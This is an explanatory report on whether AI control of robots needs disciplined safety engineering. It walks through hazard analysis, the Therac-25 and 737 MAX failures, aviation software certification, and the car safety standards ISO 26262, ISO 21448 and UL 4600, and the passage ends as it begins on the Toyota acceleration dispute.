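# Does AI control of robots need disciplined safety engineering?

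## What is safety engineering, and why are learned controllers hard for it?

Safety engineering is the work of finding out how a machine could hurt people and changing it until the remaining risk is low enough for society to accept. Safety engineers work on reactors, aircraft, trains, medical devices and industrial robots. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), the rigorous methods mostly date from after the Second World War, when the nuclear, airline, chemical and missile industries were each responsible for dangerous new equipment. Airliners are the usual example of its success. At the 2022 accident rate given in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

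Those methods were developed for machines whose behaviour somebody had written down. A learned controller is software that chooses, or helps to choose, a machine's movements, and its behaviour comes mainly from training on data. Engineers supply examples and a measure of error, and an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the error on the examples is small. The National Academies say their most important finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures. They add that the two groups have very little contact.

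### The safety engineering cycle

A hazard is a state of the machine and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a robot arm moving toward a person whom its sensors have not detected. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. Zero risk is not on offer, and the level that people tolerate depends on the setting: an aircraft in airline service faces a different standard from the same aircraft in military service. Handbooks divide the work up differently, but it runs roughly like this:

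1. Identify the hazards. The team goes through hardware, software, users and surroundings, and through the accident history of similar machines.
2. Rate severity and likelihood. Under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the American military standard, a hazard that could kill is "catastrophic". If it is likely to occur sometime in the machine's life, the risk is "high". Making it "improbable", which means roughly less than one in a million, brings the risk down to "medium" and no further.
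3. Write safety requirements, precise enough that a test can show whether the machine meets them.
4. Design against the hazards, in a fixed order of preference. Removing the hazard altogether comes first, then a less dangerous design, then a device that interrupts the accident, then a warning. Signs, procedures and training come last, and the Department of Defense advises against relying on them alone where someone could die.
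5. Verify each requirement. The National Academies want a team separate from the designers and builders to do this.
6. Control changes. Someone records every modification and rechecks whatever it could have disturbed. A fault that a software change introduces into behaviour that worked before is a regression.
7. Learn from incidents, and go back to the list of hazards with what they reveal.

Many standards assign an integrity level, a grade that sets how rigorous the engineering must be according to how much harm a failure could do. Aviation and the car industry each have their own scale. In many industries the team gathers its results into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For a car or a robot, engineers call this setting the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (roads, weather,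 speeds, tasks) its makers designed it for. A safety case for driving on dry motorways in daylight provides no evidence that the car is safe in snow.

### One requirement, traced twice

Take an arm that shares a factory floor with workers. The hazard is the one above, and a heavy arm can kill. The obvious requirement is that the robot stops before touching a person, but nobody can build or test that until they know when braking has to begin. Robot engineers use a method called speed and separation monitoring, which NIST, the American measurement and standards institute, describes as preventing contact by limiting the robot's speed and keeping an adequate distance. The smallest distance that still lets the robot stop in time is the protective separation distance, a term that *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* takes from ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification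 for robots working beside people. It is a sum:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ is how far the person can move toward the robot before the robot stops, $S_r$ is how far the robot travels before it reacts, and $S_s$ is how far it then travels before stopping. $C$ is how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. The last two terms cover measurement error in the positions of the person and the robot. The person's movement and the stopping distance are the largest terms in practice, according to *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), a blog post from Veo Robotics, a company in this business.

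For an arm moving at 2 metres per second whose controller takes 50 milliseconds to respond, Veo Robotics' *How Snappy Is Your Robot?* (2020) gives a total of 91 centimetres. The delay accounts for 18 of those centimetres, because in 50 milliseconds the arm moves 10 centimetres and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second comes 8 centimetres closer.

So the requirement becomes: at 2 metres per second, the controller must command a stop as soon as anyone is within 91 centimetres. With hand-written code the design is short. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object, and one line of the program compares that number with 0.91 and triggers the brakes. A reviewer can point to the line and write the number of the requirement next to it. Testers push a dummy to 92, 91 and 90 centimetres with the arm at full speed and full load, and time the stop. Nobody has to test 47 centimetres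 to know what the comparison does at 47 centimetres, because the line treats every number below 0.91 alike. (The scanner and the brakes still need tests of their own.)

The main reason to replace this with a neural network is that it is slow. Factories typically set a fixed speed for the arm based on the worst collision possible at that workplace, which makes production very slow. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system in which networks locate the people in the workspace and the arm runs as fast as their distance from it allows.

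Such a design may well keep the line with 0.91 in it. But the distance it compares now comes from the network, so the worker's safety depends on a new requirement: the network must locate every person within 91 centimetres. Engineers cannot write this requirement down properly, because a person may be crouching, half hidden by a pallet, or wearing a welding mask, and no engineer can define "person" in terms of pixels. Instead, they have a set of training examples. As the National Academies point out, those examples are the specification, and it is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs.

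A reviewer also no longer has a line of code to trace the requirement to. Whatever makes the network respond to a crouching worker is spread over its parameters, and engineers cannot check them for gaps by reading them. If the network maps camera images directly to motor commands, there is no longer even a comparison with 0.91.

The worst loss is probably confidence about inputs that nobody tested. Suppose the network finds the person in all of 10,000 test images. Expecting it to succeed on another image assumes that inputs between the tested ones get answers between the tested answers, but in raw pixels every image is far from every other. Networks also rely on the wrong cues. The National Academies mention a classifier for telling bears from dogs that depended on snow in the background. A person detector could depend on high-visibility vests in the same way, and it would pass every test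 in a factory where the testers wear them.

The National Academies compare 97.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a common expectation for safety-critical systems of one error in a billion. The two error rates differ by a factor of thirty million. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figure comes from a 2019 classifier, and mislabelling a photograph is different from a dangerous failure of a whole machine. A robot also processes many images a second, so a single miss may not matter. But misses tend to come together, since a posture that causes a miss in one frame will often cause another in the next. The academies conclude that the rest of the system has to make up for the learned part's errors, for instance by using radar or lidar (laser ranging) as a second source of data.

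Much of safety engineering still applies to learned controllers. The hazard and the 91 centimetres are the same, and a team is still responsible for the brakes, the test with the dummy and the record of changes when the controller is a neural network.

### When nothing is broken

Functional safety is protection against harm from faults in hardware or software, such as a snapped camera cable that causes a robot arm to hit someone. It has long-established remedies, including self-checks and spare components. A robot can also cause harm when nothing is broken, because its perception or judgement is not good enough for the situation. This is a performance shortfall, and an example is a network that fails to detect a crouching worker even though the camera and computer work perfectly. The usual remedies for faults do little here, because a second copy of the same network will miss the same worker.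 Standards bodies treat the two problems separately. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, and ISO 21448 covers performance shortfalls in road vehicles. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar widening of safety concerns in robotics, from faults to limits on the force of contact with people, and then to the behaviour of the learned system as a whole.

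Performance shortfalls are one case of an older problem, which is that a system can work as specified and still be unsafe. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that reliability and safety are different properties and that engineers constantly confuse them. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had reliable parts. Its landing legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded during the descent, which was expected. The software interpreted the signal as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. A system can also be unreliable but safe, like a robot arm that harmlessly halts whenever dust drifts past the scanner.

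### Which failures were avoidable?

In this report, engineering is disciplined if, for each serious hazard a competent team could foresee, the makers can produce the requirement, the design measure, the test result and a record of what has changed since. It is sloppy if any of these is missing and the makers could have had it. Neither definition depends on the amount of documentation. A system's accident record alone can't prove that its engineering was disciplined or sloppy.

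An accident counts as an avoidable engineering failure if a practice known and available at the time would probably have exposed or contained the hazard. If good practice at the time would also have missed the hazard, the accident shows a limit of the discipline. If people knew about the danger but kept the machine running, or did not tell those who needed to know, the failure was in management or disclosure. A series of accidents can fall into more than one of these categories.

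Accidents look easier to prevent in hindsight, because once investigators know which input caused the damage, anyone can describe a test that includes it. To argue that a safety practice would have prevented an accident, an investigator therefore needs evidence that the practice was known beforehand, such as a standard, an earlier product or a written recommendation. The practice also has to work for someone who does not yet know which input is dangerous.

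The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. They had no detailed information on how AECL developed the software, so some of their account is inference.

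The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times as strong, because a filter on a rotating turntable absorbed most of the beam. The hazard was that the strong beam could turn on without the right equipment in front of it. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. For the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software.

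On 21 March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, moved the cursor back, changed it to "e" for electrons and quickly moved through the other fields. The program took about 8 seconds to set the machine's magnets and did not properly register edits made in that time. The console displayed "Malfunction 54", which was not explained in the clinic's manuals, and a dose reading that was far too low. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient died five months later. On 11 April, a second patient received a fatal overdose after the same sequence of keys.

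Better testing probably would not have found the bug. In *Medical Devices*, a later account, Leveson judged the software so needlessly complex that standard testing would most likely have missed the known errors. But dropping the interlocks was still an avoidable engineering failure, because they could have controlled the hazard even with the bug undetected. The evidence for this is unusually good, because the Therac-20 contained the same bug. At the University of Chicago, it blew fuses and tripped breakers when new students were learning the console, but did nothing worse because independent circuits kept the beam off. AECL had helped to build the Therac-20 and knew how it worked. Its 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 nevertheless left out programming errors, and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at $10^{-11}$ with no justification.

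After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a consultant advised AECL in writing to add an independent check on the turntable's position, and the Canadian regulator asked for one that November. AECL did not add it, and four of the six overdoses came after the consultant's report. This check might not have caught the Tyler error, though, because the beam settings rather than the turntable seem to have been wrong there.

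The events also fit the description of a disclosure failure. The Tyler physicist said that after the March overdose, AECL staff told him they knew of no other overexposures, but the company had investigated the Hamilton accident the summer before. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April, four days before the second overdose there.

### The dispute

Few people would defend the Therac-25, but people disagree about how to decide whether a robot is safe enough to release. Some treat engineering process as a precondition and would not allow deployment without a sound safety case, because a rare, lethal hazard may not appear in operating data until it kills someone. Others think measured results are enough. In their view, if a fleet injures fewer people than the human drivers or workers it replaces, the documents behind it matter little, and delaying it means more people get hurt.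 A third group wants engineering process for the hazards that engineers can foresee and operating data for the rest. Even advocates of process see drawbacks. Leveson and Turner warned that overly strict standards can inhibit progress and lock in outdated techniques, and that companies may feel they have done their duty once they comply. The National Academies describe the same tension, saying that safety suffers if society sets the level of tolerable risk too high and innovation suffers if it sets the level too low.

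## How does aviation make software safe, and why did the 737 MAX fail?

Aviation engineers list what the whole aircraft has to do and ask how each function could go wrong before they decide how carefully programmers must write and test each program. Three industry guidelines describe most of this work. ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft and their systems, ARP4761 covers methods of safety assessment, and DO-178C covers software. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, accepts these methods, though manufacturers may use others.

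### From the aircraft down to the code

The first step is a functional hazard assessment. For each function, such as controlling whether the nose points up or down, the team asks what would happen if the aircraft lost it or if it operated when nobody wanted it to, and grades the effect. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines five grades and limits how often effects of each grade may occur. DO-178C has a matching software level for each grade. These levels are aviation's version of integrity levels.

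| Grade | Effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about $10^{-9}$ | A |
| Hazardous | Crew overloaded, or a few people seriously or fatally injured | about $10^{-7}$ | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about $10^{-5}$ | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about $10^{-3}$, no calculation needed | D |
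| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E |

It would be catastrophic if the nose pitched down without a command and the crew could not stop it. Engineers then propose a design and draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would cause this. Suppose one computer issues a wrong command once in 100,000 hours. Two independent computers that have to agree would both be wrong in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is within the limit. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if nothing can affect both computers at once, so the engineers also look for common causes, such as a shared power supply or the same mistake in both programs.

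The program in this example gets level A because a shared mistake is possible. Patmos Engineering's *ARP 4754A Introduction* explains that when programmers add a requirement of their own, they must report it back to the people responsible for the system and its safety analysis, who check that it does no harm.

### One in a billion

The catastrophic limit comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

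$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record. It also warns against relying on the figure alone. No single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely, and a calculated probability of one in a billion means little if experience shows that the condition happens.

Aviation engineers do not assign software a failure probability of its own. Failure rates suit parts such as valves, which wear out and whose failures can be counted. A program does not wear out, and it does the same thing every time it has the same inputs and internal state. Any mistake in it has been there since the first day. How often that mistake causes a failure depends on how often the inputs that trigger it occur. Nobody knows that beforehand, and nobody can run a program for the billions of hours needed to measure it before release.

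Regulators therefore assess the work that went into the software. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, its developers use planned methods to find errors in the requirements, design and code, and they do more of this when a failure would do more harm. DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A, where a failure would do the most harm, 26 for level D and none for level E. The label "level A" describes how people developed and checked the software. The belief that such software rarely fails dangerously rests mainly on experience with aircraft.

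### Four tests instead of eight

Under DO-178C, testers derive their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Rapita Systems' *What is MC/DC?* notes that level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

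Imagine a computer that raises the spoilers, the panels on top of the wings that help an aircraft slow down after landing, when "(A and B) or C" is true. A means that the left landing gear is compressed, B that the right landing gear is compressed, and C that the wheels are spinning. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | Spoilers rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
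| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes within each pair. According to LDRA, a company that sells testing tools, a decision with $n$ conditions needs at least $n + 1$ tests, while exhaustive testing needs $2^n$. For ten conditions, that means at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

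If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the software would raise the spoilers in test 2 when it should not, revealing the mistake. A misplaced bracket is harder to catch. The faulty version "A and (B or C)" gives the right answer in all four tests, and a coverage tool would report full coverage. It fails only when the left gear is not compressed and the wheels are spinning, a combination that none of the four tests includes. Changing test 4 to A false, B true and C true would catch this mistake, but would miss the same mistake with A and B swapped, "B and (A or C)".

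The method is also time-consuming. It took about 40 percent of the total testing time for the attitude-control software of HETE-2, a science satellite, but it found errors that weaker coverage could not have found.

A more serious limit is that these tests check the code only against its requirements. For example, a requirement to raise the spoilers whenever the wheels are spinning, with no other check, may be unsafe. Software that meets it can pass every test at level A and still cause a crash.

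### Review from outside

DO-178C also requires independent checking. At level A, someone other than the author must do the checking for 30 of the 71 objectives. For the most critical functions, makers often add dissimilar redundancy, which means a second computer with a different processor and a program from a different team. The Airbus A320, for example, has two types of flight-control computer, and if the main type fails, the other can still move the control surfaces on the tail. This helps against programming mistakes but much less against a wrong requirement, since two good teams will both implement it as written.

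The last check is certification. An airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has approved its design. Regulators lack the staff to examine everything, so most delegate some approvals to employees of the manufacturer, who act on the regulator's behalf.

This system has helped make flying as safe as it is, but the 737 MAX passed through it and then crashed twice in five months. To find out how that happened, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

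### The 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, and it might not have met the handling rules for tight turns at high speed. To correct this, Boeing added a function to the flight-control computer called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too high, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

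Flight tests then showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, and Boeing extended MCAS to deal with that too. The tail has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further. Boeing raised the maximum movement per activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor was stuck at a high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. If the pilots corrected this with their trim switches, MCAS would soon push the nose down again.

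On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a notice from the Australian investigators who assisted. Maintenance staff had fitted a faulty sensor before the aircraft's previous flight. The crew of that flight had similar trouble but did not report it fully. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, attributes the loss of control to that sensor, the only source of data for a system that Boeing had not disclosed.

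Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, bringing the deaths from the two accidents to 346. The Ethiopian investigators' probable cause, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, was again a series of nose-down commands from MCAS based on a wrong angle-of-attack reading. The NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, complained that the Ethiopian report left out its evidence that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. What broke the sensor hardly matters for judging the design, because sensors fail for many reasons and a safe design has to survive all of them.

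### Four seconds

Boeing's case that MCAS was safe depended on how pilots would respond to a fault. FAA guidance for test flights allows one second to recognise a fault and three more to react, and manufacturers seem to have adopted these four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the tail at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move the tail 1.08 degrees, which Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome.

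This assumption became more important when Boeing raised the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Under the old limit, the tail would have stopped moving after just over two seconds, before the pilots were expected to react. Under the new one, it kept moving for about nine seconds. Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, because the crew would rebalance the aircraft each time.

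The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study supporting the FAA's four-second figure for pilot response. The figure is realistic for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer to recognise and respond to abnormal events, even ones they were expecting. A failed angle-of-attack sensor also sets off other alarms, which could distract the crew from the movement of the tail. Boeing had not fully assessed the crew's workload with all of this happening at once.

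### Analysis that stopped too early

Boeing revised the MCAS requirements several times. Its safety assessment covered revision C, which had values for high speed only. Revision D added low-speed values, and the aircraft flew with revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any revision after C. Boeing's reason was that it considered high speed the critical case.

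In a separate analysis, Boeing examined combinations of failures across the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered only the worst combination, in which one sensor gave no reading and the other gave a wrong one. That combination was already catastrophic without MCAS, so Boeing did not update the analysis after adding it. As a result, the analysis never covered the simpler failure in which just one sensor gave a wrong reading.

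Boeing's risk calculation was also lenient. Boeing rated one MCAS failure as hazardous, which meant it could occur at most once in 10 million flight hours. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the system's failure rate by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the plane would be in a particular range of flight conditions. MCAS itself could then fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. The panel thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests and that using it this way was not standard practice.

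### What pilots and regulators knew

During certification, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft manual for flight crews. As a result, the FAA board that decided on pilot training was not fully aware of the system and could not judge what training it required. Some FAA staff heard about MCAS in briefings, but the written description was scattered across several documents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that an FAA engineer reading those documents would not have learned which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the tail.

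The FAA had little capacity to examine Boeing's work more closely. Boeing's organisation for delegated approvals had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first kept approval of the safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated that too. There were also signs that Boeing's delegated engineers were under undue pressure. The panel believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, though it did not object to delegation itself, which most regulators use.

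Boeing's secrecy about MCAS matters more for the first crash than for the second, because the NTSB points out that Boeing had given every 737 MAX operator information on MCAS four months before the Ethiopian accident.

### Where the discipline failed

MCAS did what its requirements specified. When the angle-of-attack sensor reading was high, the software moved the tail at the specified rate and up to the specified limit. Like the Mars Polar Lander's software, it could have passed every test that checked the code against its requirements. The failure occurred earlier, in the hazard assessment, the requirements and the control of changes.

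A practice known at the time would probably have contained the hazard. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) had already told designers to assume the failure of any single component during a flight, however unlikely, and to make sure the crew could still cope. Comparing two sensors was an old way to meet that rule, and the aircraft already had a second sensor. Boeing's own design instructions told designers to remove a hazard or design protection against it before relying on pilots. After the crashes, Boeing changed the software so that MCAS operates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a wrong reading, and never moves the tail further than the pilots can counteract with the control column.

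A new hazard assessment alone might not have been enough. The engineers could have analysed the 2.5 degrees, again assumed that pilots would react in four seconds, and reached the same answer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had the impression that Boeing used its hazard assessments to record designs it had already chosen. A trial in which ordinary airline pilots faced a failed sensor and all the resulting alarms would have been a better check. Boeing could have planned this trial without hindsight, because a failed sensor belongs on any list of things that can go wrong.

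The case also shows that paperwork does not guarantee safety. The panel found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rules for modified aircraft. Those rules directed attention to the parts that had changed, and the many long documents produced for certification made MCAS harder to notice. The engineering was still sloppy by the definition used here, because Boeing had no safety analysis for the version of MCAS it put into service.

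### The A320 software of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command. It diverted to Tampa, where about 15 people went to hospital. Airbus traced the problem to one of the flight-control computers and said on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to flight control. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive the same day, requiring airlines to fix each aircraft before its next normal flight. For most aircraft, the fix was to reinstall the previous version of the software, which took a few hours. By 1 December, Airbus said that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

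The vulnerability came with a software update, so this looks like a regression that got through the whole certification process. The main difference from the Boeing case was the remedy regulators ordered. The FAA acted nine days after the Lion Air crash, sooner than the Europeans did after the JetBlue flight, but it ordered a change to the flight manual, telling crews how to deal with a runaway tail. Safety engineers rank warnings and procedures as the weakest measures, and this one left MCAS unchanged for the four months until the second crash. The European directive removed the hazard, which was easier for Airbus because it had an older software version to return to. The 737 MAX had never flown passengers without MCAS, so removing the hazard would have meant grounding the fleet.

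### How much of this suits robots?

Aviation's methods developed around designs that change slowly. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it nearly five years later. Robot makers may want to release new software every week. In principle, aviation's rule for modifications can accommodate such frequent releases. The FAA requires every change to be assessed, but if the change is harmless, the assessment can be a short statement that the existing safety analysis still applies.

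That statement is hard to write honestly. Boeing's low-speed change to MCAS was an addition to a table of numbers, and experienced engineers still misjudged its effect on the aircraft. When engineers retrain a neural network, every parameter may change, and nobody can tell from the list of changes which behaviour is different. The analysis then has to rely on new tests. Code coverage is not much help there, because the same few lines of arithmetic run for every input. Regulators have begun to write aviation guidance for machine learning, but DO-178C was written for programs whose requirements people can trace to code.

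Robots also differ from airliners in their surroundings. Airliners fly between prepared runways under air traffic control, while robots on streets and in homes meet things nobody anticipated, even within the conditions they were designed for. The National Academies conclude that such systems need a permanent cycle of detecting novelties, collecting data on them and retraining. Robots therefore need frequent updates to stay safe, and adopting aviation's slower pace would create a hazard.

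Airliners also have two trained pilots, and Boeing still expected too much of them. A warehouse worker or pedestrian has no training in handling a robot's faults and may not know anything is wrong. Robot makers therefore have even less reason to rely on quick human reactions as their main protection.

Engineers would have to recalculate the one-in-a-billion figure before applying it to robots. A failure that kills one bystander could count as hazardous on the aviation scale, which has a limit of one in 10 million hours. A fleet of 100,000 robots working ten hours a day accumulates a million hours daily, so each such failure condition could kill someone every ten days at that limit.

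An airliner at 10,000 metres cannot stop and wait for help, so aviation spends a lot on keeping functions running after a failure. A factory arm or a delivery robot has the advantage that it can often stop where it is, so its minimal risk condition may need little more than working brakes and a reliable way to trigger them. But a drone has to land first, and a walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone.

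## What do car safety rules require of software?

Carmakers grade hazards much as aircraft makers do, but they also consider whether the driver could prevent the accident. If most drivers could, the engineering may be less rigorous. The industry's main standard, ISO 26262, was published in 2011, with a second edition in 2018. It covers functional safety, which means protection from harm caused by faults in a car's electronics and software. American law does not require anyone to follow it, but carmakers commonly require their suppliers to.

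### From a hazard to an integrity level

Under ISO 26262, a team takes each hazard, imagines it in a particular driving situation and rates it on three scales:

| Scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Light or moderate injuries | Severe injuries, survival probable | Survival uncertain, or death | |
| Exposure | Very rare situation | Under 1 percent of driving time | 1 to 10 percent | Over 10 percent |
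| Controllability | At least 99 percent of drivers could avoid harm | At least 90 percent | Fewer than 90 percent | |

A table in the standard turns the three ratings into an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. Adding up the ratings gives the same answer. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, the maker's ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a fault makes a car brake as hard as it can on a motorway. A lorry is one second behind, and its driver takes a second and a half to react, so the lorry will hit the car even if its brakes are as good as the car's. People could die, so severity is 3. Many cars spend more than a tenth of their driving time on motorways, so exposure is 4. The car's driver cannot release the brakes and the lorry driver has too little time, so controllability is 3. The total is 10, which puts the hazard at level D.

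These ratings are judgements. Another team might count only the time spent with a vehicle close behind, rate exposure 3 and arrive at C. It could even get down to A by defining the situation more narrowly (on a motorway, at night, in rain, with a lorry behind), but the standard warns against this. Unintended full acceleration is harder to rate because the driver still has brakes. With the other ratings unchanged, the level is C if at least 90 percent of drivers would stop the car in time, and B if at least 99 percent would. As with Boeing's four seconds, the amount of engineering depends on an estimate of how people behave when surprised.

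For the braking hazard, the top requirement is that the car must never brake fully without a valid command. Engineers work out how quickly the car has to detect and cancel a false command, and derive requirements for each sensor, chip and program. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for hardware. At level D, random failures must break the top requirement less than once in 100 million hours, a total that a million cars driven an hour a day would reach in 100 days. At most 1 percent of failures in the relevant hardware may break the requirement on their own with no check to catch them.

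Car safety rules set no failure rate for software, for the same reason as in aviation. Instead, the recommended methods become stricter as the safety level rises. At level D, testers should use modified condition/decision coverage, which aviation uses for its most critical programs, and the final assessors must be independent of the department that developed the system. A team may depart from a recommended method if it can justify the alternative. It may also split a level D requirement between two components developed to level B, if they are independent enough that a single mistake cannot make both fail. For example, one program could compute the braking command and another could check it.

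### Braking for a bridge

A car can also brake needlessly when every component is working. Automatic emergency braking often relies on radar, and a steel bridge reflects radar strongly. If the software mistakes the reflection for a stopped car and brakes, the lorry driver behind is in the same danger as before, but there is no fault for the methods of ISO 26262 to catch.

ISO 21448, which came out in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, deals with such performance shortfalls. It sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them:

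| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The car ahead brakes in daylight and the system responds correctly | A situation nobody thought of, which the system happens to handle |
| Unsafe | The radar software takes a steel bridge for a stopped car | An odd-shaped trailer, never tested, that the system fails to detect |

The aim is to shrink both sets of unsafe situations. Once engineers know about the bridge, they can require a camera to confirm what the radar reports, limit how hard the system brakes, or disable it where it is unreliable, and then test the change. They have to balance false braking against missed braking, because a car that waits for its camera will brake late, or not at all, for some real obstacles in fog.

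Teams have to search for the unknown situations. They study what can fool each sensor, drive on many kinds of road, generate random variations in simulation and review near misses from customers' cars. Once found, a dangerous situation is known, but it stays dangerous until somebody changes the design. Nobody can count the situations still missing from the list, so ISO 21448 has makers decide in advance how much remaining risk is acceptable and then argue that they have got below that level.

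European law makes a similar distinction. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles, uses "functional safety" for malfunctions and "operational safety" for hazards that arise without a system fault, such as missed detections, fog and foreseeable misuse.

Neither ISO standard gives much guidance on training data, which is the subject of ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety engineers on a panel at the 2026 congress of SAE, the vehicle engineers' association, still considered hazard analysis and traceable requirements highly relevant. The engineers said these older methods must be extended to cover dependence on data and performance that drifts over time.

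### A safety case for a car with no driver

Without a driver, engineers lose most of the credit for controllability, because the people inside the car usually cannot intervene. Besides driving, a driver notices smoke, makes sure that children have fastened their seat belts, follows a police officer's hand signals and decides whether the car is fit to continue after a bump.

UL 4600, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. It requires the maker to write a safety case, with claims, an argument for each claim and evidence for each argument. It does not prescribe any technology, number of test miles or pass mark.

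Suppose the claim is that a robotaxi will not hit pedestrians who cross unlit streets within its operational design domain. The argument might be that the car can stop from its top speed within 40 metres and detects pedestrians 60 metres away. The evidence would be braking trials on wet roads, and detection tests with people in dark clothes or half hidden by parked cars. An assessor would ask what happens when a sensor is dirty, and whether the tests included wheelchair users.

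Much of UL 4600 consists of prompts like these. Makers must always address some of them and may skip others only if they give a reason. The prompts cover maintenance, software updates, passengers who misbehave and what the car does after a crash. The standard also includes warnings about weak arguments, such as treating a lack of crashes during testing as proof of safety. Someone independent must assess the result.

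After release, makers still have to track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when part of the argument is false. If the fleet turns out to detect pedestrians at only 35 metres on rainy nights, the argument above has failed, even if the cars have hit nobody yet.

UL 4600 is voluntary, and it lets manufacturers decide how safe is safe enough. A company could also write a persuasive safety case for a car it has already decided to sell, a problem also seen in Boeing's hazard assessments. But outsiders can at least check a written case for missing tests.

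### The Toyota dispute

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the writing of UL 4600, had earlier testified against Toyota in the best-known dispute about car software. The dispute began in August 2009, when a Lexus sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing all four members of the family inside. A floor mat meant for another model had almost certainly trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled millions of cars because of floor mats and, later, pedals that stuck. But many owners had complained of sudden acceleration that neither problem seemed to explain. They suspected the electronic throttle, in which a computer reads the pedal's position and controls how far the throttle opens.

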